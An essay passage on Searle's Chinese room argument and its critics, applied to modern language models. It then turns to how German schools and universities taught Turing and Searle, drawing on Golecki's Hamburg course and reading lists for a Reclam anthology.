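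Defenders of the brain-simulator reply, which came from Berkeley and MIT, imagine a program that copies, nerve cell by nerve cell, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker who reads the story and answers. They argue that if we deny that the machine understands, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replaces the baskets with an enormous set of water pipes, with a valve for each connection between nerve cells. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and the right answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states.

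Riebe sets out the view of the brain behind this answer. Searle thinks that brain processes cause pains and thoughts much as the behaviour of molecules makes a table solid. The table is solid though no single molecule is, and a person can be in pain though no single nerve cell is. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. To think, an artificial machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and he argues that a simulation doesn't have these powers, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

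But a simulated pocket calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and Searle never identifies the causal power that would decide it. His opponents can press him with a case in which surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way, and she goes on talking as before. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle accepts that in such a case a person's inner life might shrink away while their voice went on saying that all was well. This is consistent, but it means that no listener could ever detect the loss.

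### The luminous room

In January 1990 *Scientific American* printed an article by Searle alongside one by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. They offered a parallel argument that somebody might have used in the 1860s against James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light is an electromagnetic wave:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
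4. Therefore, electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

The claim about forces rests on a thought experiment in which a man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this should produce electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. Maxwell was right, and the magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low and they are far too weak for anyone to see. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. A magnet waved once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, since wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency. The Churchlands conclude that our impressions of a small, slow case are a poor guide to the same process at full scale. They think research must settle whether syntax can suffice for semantics.

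Searle replied that the parallel fails because physics explains how electromagnetic radiation causes what we see, whereas symbols as such have no causal powers beyond triggering the program's next step. That is true of symbols on paper, but in a running machine the symbols are voltages, which have plenty of causal powers. The Churchlands do lack a theory that would explain how computation gives rise to meaning, as Maxwell's theory explains light. Being unable to see how computation could do this is a weak argument against them, but they give no positive reason to think that the room understands.

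The Churchlands expected rule-based AI to fail and did not defend it. They put their hopes in neural networks. Searle responded by imagining a gym full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the job of one unit in a network. The Churchlands replied that no nerve cell in their own heads knew English.

### Where Searle parts from Turing and Putnam

Turing was willing to judge whether a machine thinks by its answers. Searle's Chinese room produces perfect answers without understanding, so behaviour cannot be sufficient for thought. Critics asked how Searle then knows that other people understand anything. He replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He adds that the study of the mind takes the existence of minds for granted, as physics does with physical objects. This defends his concept of understanding but gives no way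 to tell whether an unfamiliar machine understands anything.

Block's giant list of conversations is not a counterexample to Putnam's functionalism, but the Chinese room is harder to answer because its rule book can be organised in any way. The man can work by hand through any table of states a functionalist writes down. Searle's example is therefore more general than Block's, though it relies more on our intuition about whether the man and his papers could together understand Chinese.

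The two also disagreed about where meaning comes from. Putnam later held that it depends partly on the world and on other speakers, but Searle argued in *Intentionality* (1983) that meanings are in the head. Intentionality is the property mental states have of being about something. Searle thinks that brains produce it, while books and computers get it only from the people who use them. Putnam's later view therefore gives some support to the robot reply, which adds connections to the world, but Searle's view does not.

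### Language models

Searle's argument applies to language models with little change. The rule book now contains a model's numerical weights. The man turns the incoming characters into numbers, multiplies and adds as instructed, and turns the result back into a character. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each fragment of text it produces, so at one step a second, each fragment would take him more than 6,000 years. The Churchlands would say that nobody has reliable intuitions about such a case, while Searle would say that doing the steps faster adds no meaning.

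Some recent experiments look like evidence for Searle's side. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to explain concepts and then to use them. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme. The researchers argue that a person who could give the explanation would not fail in this way. But these results concern particular models, which newer ones have since overtaken, and Searle's argument does not depend on them, because the man in his Chinese room makes no mistakes.

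Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined a model's internal activity instead, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", they found a pattern of activity that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In this case, at least, the model combined two facts rather than retrieving a ready-made reply as Block's machine would.

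The researchers supplied the label "Texas", as Searle could object, but the swap would have had the same effect under any label. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model has organised inner states of the sort functionalists ask for, but it doesn't settle what those states are about. On Putnam's later view, a model might refer to Texas through the people whose writing it learned from, much as someone who has never been there does. Beckermann's test is whether a system can pick out the thing a word refers to. A model trained only on text could not, but many current models also accept images and can find the hamburger in a photograph. Searle's answer to the robot reply applies here too, since the photograph reaches the program as more numbers. But that argument may also count against human understanding. The brain receives electrical pulses from the eye, and nobody doubts for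 that reason that people understand what they see.

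## The anthology in German-language teaching

Teachers in Germany were already assigning Turing and Searle before the anthology appeared, but it is not known whether any of them later assigned the anthology itself. It is missing from the reading lists of a Hamburg guide for teachers and of two student talks from 2005, but a few lists from one city can't show what schools and universities across Germany, Austria and Switzerland were using. Reclam still expected to sell copies when it reprinted the anthology in 2002, but the reprint doesn't show that teachers were buying it.

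### What teachers already had

Golecki's guide lists four German versions of Turing's essay that were available to teachers by 1994. The magazine *Kursbuch* printed the full essay in 1967. Bernhard Dotzler and Friedrich Kittler published another complete translation in *Intelligence Service* (1987), a selection of Turing's writings. Shortened versions appeared in 1986 in Hofstadter and Dennett's *Einsicht ins Ich* and in *Computer-Denken* ("Computer Thinking"), a collection that Matthias Tichy and Ekkehard Martens compiled for philosophy classes.

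It mattered which German version of Turing's paper a class used. Golecki found that in the second edition of *Einsicht ins Ich*, the witness in Turing's sample dialogue gets the addition right and answers 105721, and commented "Computerdenken?" ("Computer thinking?"). Whether a printer or an editor was responsible, pupils with that edition could not spot the deliberate mistake.

*Computer-Denken* also included a passage by the American sociologist Sherry Turkle, under the editors' heading "Die vierte Kränkung des Menschen" ("The Fourth Blow to Humankind"). Freud had written that Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis had each wounded human self-love, and the thinking machine would be the fourth blow. Bruno Heller's *Kybernetik und Computer* (1991), another collection for philosophy classes, had a companion volume of commentary. Teachers also wrote up their lessons, as in Reinhard Menges's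 report on a project with a year 11 class, "Können Computer denken?", which a journal for the teaching of philosophy printed in 1987.

Searle's work was just as easy to find. His 1980 paper was in *Einsicht ins Ich*, and Dieter Münch included a German version in *Kognitionswissenschaft* ("Cognitive Science"), a 1992 Suhrkamp anthology with a 47-page introduction. *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*, had published the exchange between Searle and the Churchlands in March 1990.

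If Zimmerli and Wolf reprinted Turing or Searle, they were not the first to make either available in German. They could still have helped teachers by putting several such papers and a long introduction in one volume that a whole class could afford. It is unknown whether they also included texts that German readers could not get elsewhere.

### Golecki's Hamburg course

Hamburg's education authority published the guide, which Golecki planned as six booklets, three on the subject and three on lessons. The lessons come from a course for the introductory year of the upper school that combined philosophy and computing. He first taught it in 1990/91 and repeated it several times. The same pupils took both subjects for a year, so he could move hours between them. He spent about 15 hours on what the question "Can computers think?" means and about 45 on whether computers can understand language.

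The pupils began with the question-asking program ELIZA. Working in pairs, they soon exposed it by typing nonsense or repeating themselves. Golecki reports that they all agreed it was not intelligent, but found it much harder to say why. One objection was that it couldn't learn.

He then gave them a program that could learn. It guesses an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. If it guesses a cat when the pupil was thinking of a dog, it asks for a question that distinguishes the two, such as whether the animal barks, and stores the question and the new animal for next time. The pupils quickly taught it imaginary animals and household objects. The program did learn in a sense, but that hardly made it intelligent, and the class had to ask what would make a program intelligent.

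In small groups, Golecki's pupils made up tasks that a computer would have to manage to convince them, such as beating the world chess champion, finding a remedy for AIDS, telling a good joke from a bad one, and translating or interpreting a poem. They then said when, if ever, they expected a computer to manage each one. About 80 per cent thought that a computer could already translate a poem well or would be able to within ten years, but more than half doubted that one would ever interpret a poem. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a translator has to decide what a line means before choosing words for it. Golecki thought the results showed a tendency to see feelings as what makes people special and to overestimate how much reasoning can be reduced to rules. He doesn't say how many pupils answered, so the percentages can't be generalised from his classes to German teenagers.

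Golecki added fetching chalk to the list. Whoever does it has to know the building and decide what to do if the caretaker's office is shut, though the task sounds trivial next to chess. The job is different if a sports teacher asks for chalk while marking out a pitch.

He used Dotzler and Kittler's translation of Turing's essay, but only the first three sections and a selection of the objections. He left out the mathematical objection because it requires specialist knowledge, and the section on learning machines for lack of time. A teacher who sets only a few pages of one essay can photocopy them. Many teachers could therefore have used a book like Zimmerli and Wolf's without their pupils ever seeing it, and reading lists would be a poor guide to that kind of use.

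The class then turned to behaviourism, the school of psychology that accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. The pupils tried to describe being sad, or being in love, purely as reactions to stimuli. Golecki's own example is a man who is angry and insulted after a slap. Described this way, his cheek reddens, his eyes water, and he turns through 180 degrees, lifts his right leg and brings it down hard on the floor. The description is accurate but leaves out the insult. The class could then see that it had been looking only at outputs with ELIZA, the questionnaire and Turing's game.

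The first 15 hours ended with five pages by the German philosopher Walter Schulz, published in 1972. Schulz distinguishes thinking as self-conscious reflection on oneself and one's actions from thinking as the production of behaviour that an observer can judge by its results. In the first sense, a computer is something that thinkers build and use, but in the second it might itself count as a thinker. Golecki thinks newer kinds of AI require a third, functionalist sense, in which thinking is defined by the functions the brain performs, whether or not a brain performs them. He suggests only hinting at functionalism in class. A text by Putnam would fit well here, so if the anthology contains one, this is where it would have been most useful to the course.

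### Apples, horseshoes and Searle

The 45 hours on language began with a program the pupils had written to encipher messages letter by letter. They changed it to replace German words with English ones. It turned "Ich weiß es nicht" ("I don't know") into "I WHITE IT NOT", because "weiß" is both a form of "to know" and the word for "white". The pupils thought a bigger dictionary and some grammar would help.

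Golecki then gave them sentences that can't be translated using grammar alone. In "Sie kaufte ihrem Sohn einen Apfel, weil er hungrig war" ("She bought her son an apple because he was hungry"), "er" refers to the son. If "hungrig" is replaced with "billig" ("cheap"), "er" refers to the apple. Both nouns are masculine, so German uses "er" for either, but English needs "he" for the son and "it" for the apple. No rule about gender or word order will pick the right pronoun. The translator has to know that boys can be hungry and apples can be cheap. Readers of English need the same kind of knowledge to understand that a shop selling alligator shoes sells shoes made from alligator skin, while a shop selling horse shoes sells shoes for horses.

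Early researchers had underestimated this. In 1947 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested treating a Russian article as English in a strange code, and Golecki's pupils began in much the same way. Today's language models translate both apple sentences correctly, so the example no longer shows a practical limit of machine translation, but it still shows why Golecki made language the test case. He wanted the class to ask whether rules for handling symbols can ever capture what people mean, the question Searle's Chinese room raises.

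Golecki's pupils also read Searle himself. The year's philosophy lessons ended with the mind-body problem, which Golecki introduced with the articles by Searle and the Churchlands from *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. This is clear evidence that a German school class read this debate, though in a magazine.

### Reading lists after 1994

The bibliographies of Part 1 of the guide and of the first two teaching modules do not list the anthology. This means very little for Part 1, which came out in the same year as the anthology, 1994. Its absence from the modules is more significant, because Golecki was still adding titles some time after the anthology came out. The modules are dated 1995 and 1996, and their March 2000 versions cite publications from as late as 1997.

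He also knew the publisher, since his bibliography for the language module lists six Reclam volumes, including works by J. L. Austin, Rudolf Carnap and W. V. O. Quine. For Searle's 1980 paper he cites Münch's anthology, and for Putnam's 1988 essay on AI a German collection that Springer published in 1996. He seems to have found what he needed in other books. This doesn't show what he thought of Zimmerli and Wolf's anthology, or even whether he knew it. The most likely place for him to recommend it was Part 2 of the guide, which he planned as a history of modern philosophers' ideas about thinking.

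Students at the University of Hamburg also worked without the anthology. For an introductory seminar called "Denkmaschinen" ("Thinking Machines") in the summer of 2005, Merkle and Zetzsche (2005) presented Turing's essay and all nine objections he discusses in *Werden Rechner jemals denken können?*. They list the essay under its English title, along with a newspaper article, the website of a Turing-test competition and some Wikipedia entries.

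In *Die Grenzen der KI*, Bonnesen and Harder (2005) present the dispute between Searle and the Churchlands. Their slides include the Churchlands' reply to Searle's gym full of people, which is that matching a brain would take 10¹⁴ people, or the population of 10,000 Earths. They conclude that whether a machine can think depends on the definition of thinking. By Searle's definition it can't, but someone who judges by output might call what it does thinking or "quasi-thinking". They list as sources the two articles in the original *Scientific American* and Suhrkamp's 1986 translation of Searle's radio lectures.

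Reclam had reprinted the anthology three years earlier, but neither pair of speakers lists it. Students willing to use Turing and the Churchlands in English had less need for a German collection. Two talks are weak evidence, though, and a lecturer may have recommended books that the speakers did not use.

More recent material for schools draws on other authors. The ZSL, Baden-Württemberg's centre for school quality and teacher training, offers ethics teachers a unit that asks whether and how machines can think. In its first double lesson, pupils work together on short passages from Manuela Lenzen's *Der elektronische Spiegel*, Byung-Chul Han's *Undinge* and *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Vernunft* by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Lenzen and Han are recent, but Weizenbaum's book appeared in German in 1977, so age alone evidently doesn't keep a text out of the classroom.

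### Reclam's own alternative

A teacher who wants only Turing's essay can now buy it separately from Reclam, in a bilingual volume with commentary that reached its second edition in 2023. The volume contains the whole essay, and pupils can check the German against the English.

Golecki's experience suggests that the commentary is useful too. He found the rules of the imitation game hard to follow on a first reading and advised drawing them on the board. He also thought that readers miss the irony of Turing's reply to Jefferson unless they know something about Jefferson. Jefferson admired the human mind and had ended his lecture with Hamlet's "What a piece of work is man!", but Golecki quotes Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who points out that Jefferson had been an exponent of frontal lobotomy in the late 1930s.

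Unlike an edition of Turing's essay alone, an anthology can print his critics alongside him. But the latest recorded printing of Zimmerli and Wolf's anthology dates from 2002, and it is uncertain whether Reclam still supplies new copies. Anyone planning to set it for a whole class may want to ask the publisher first.
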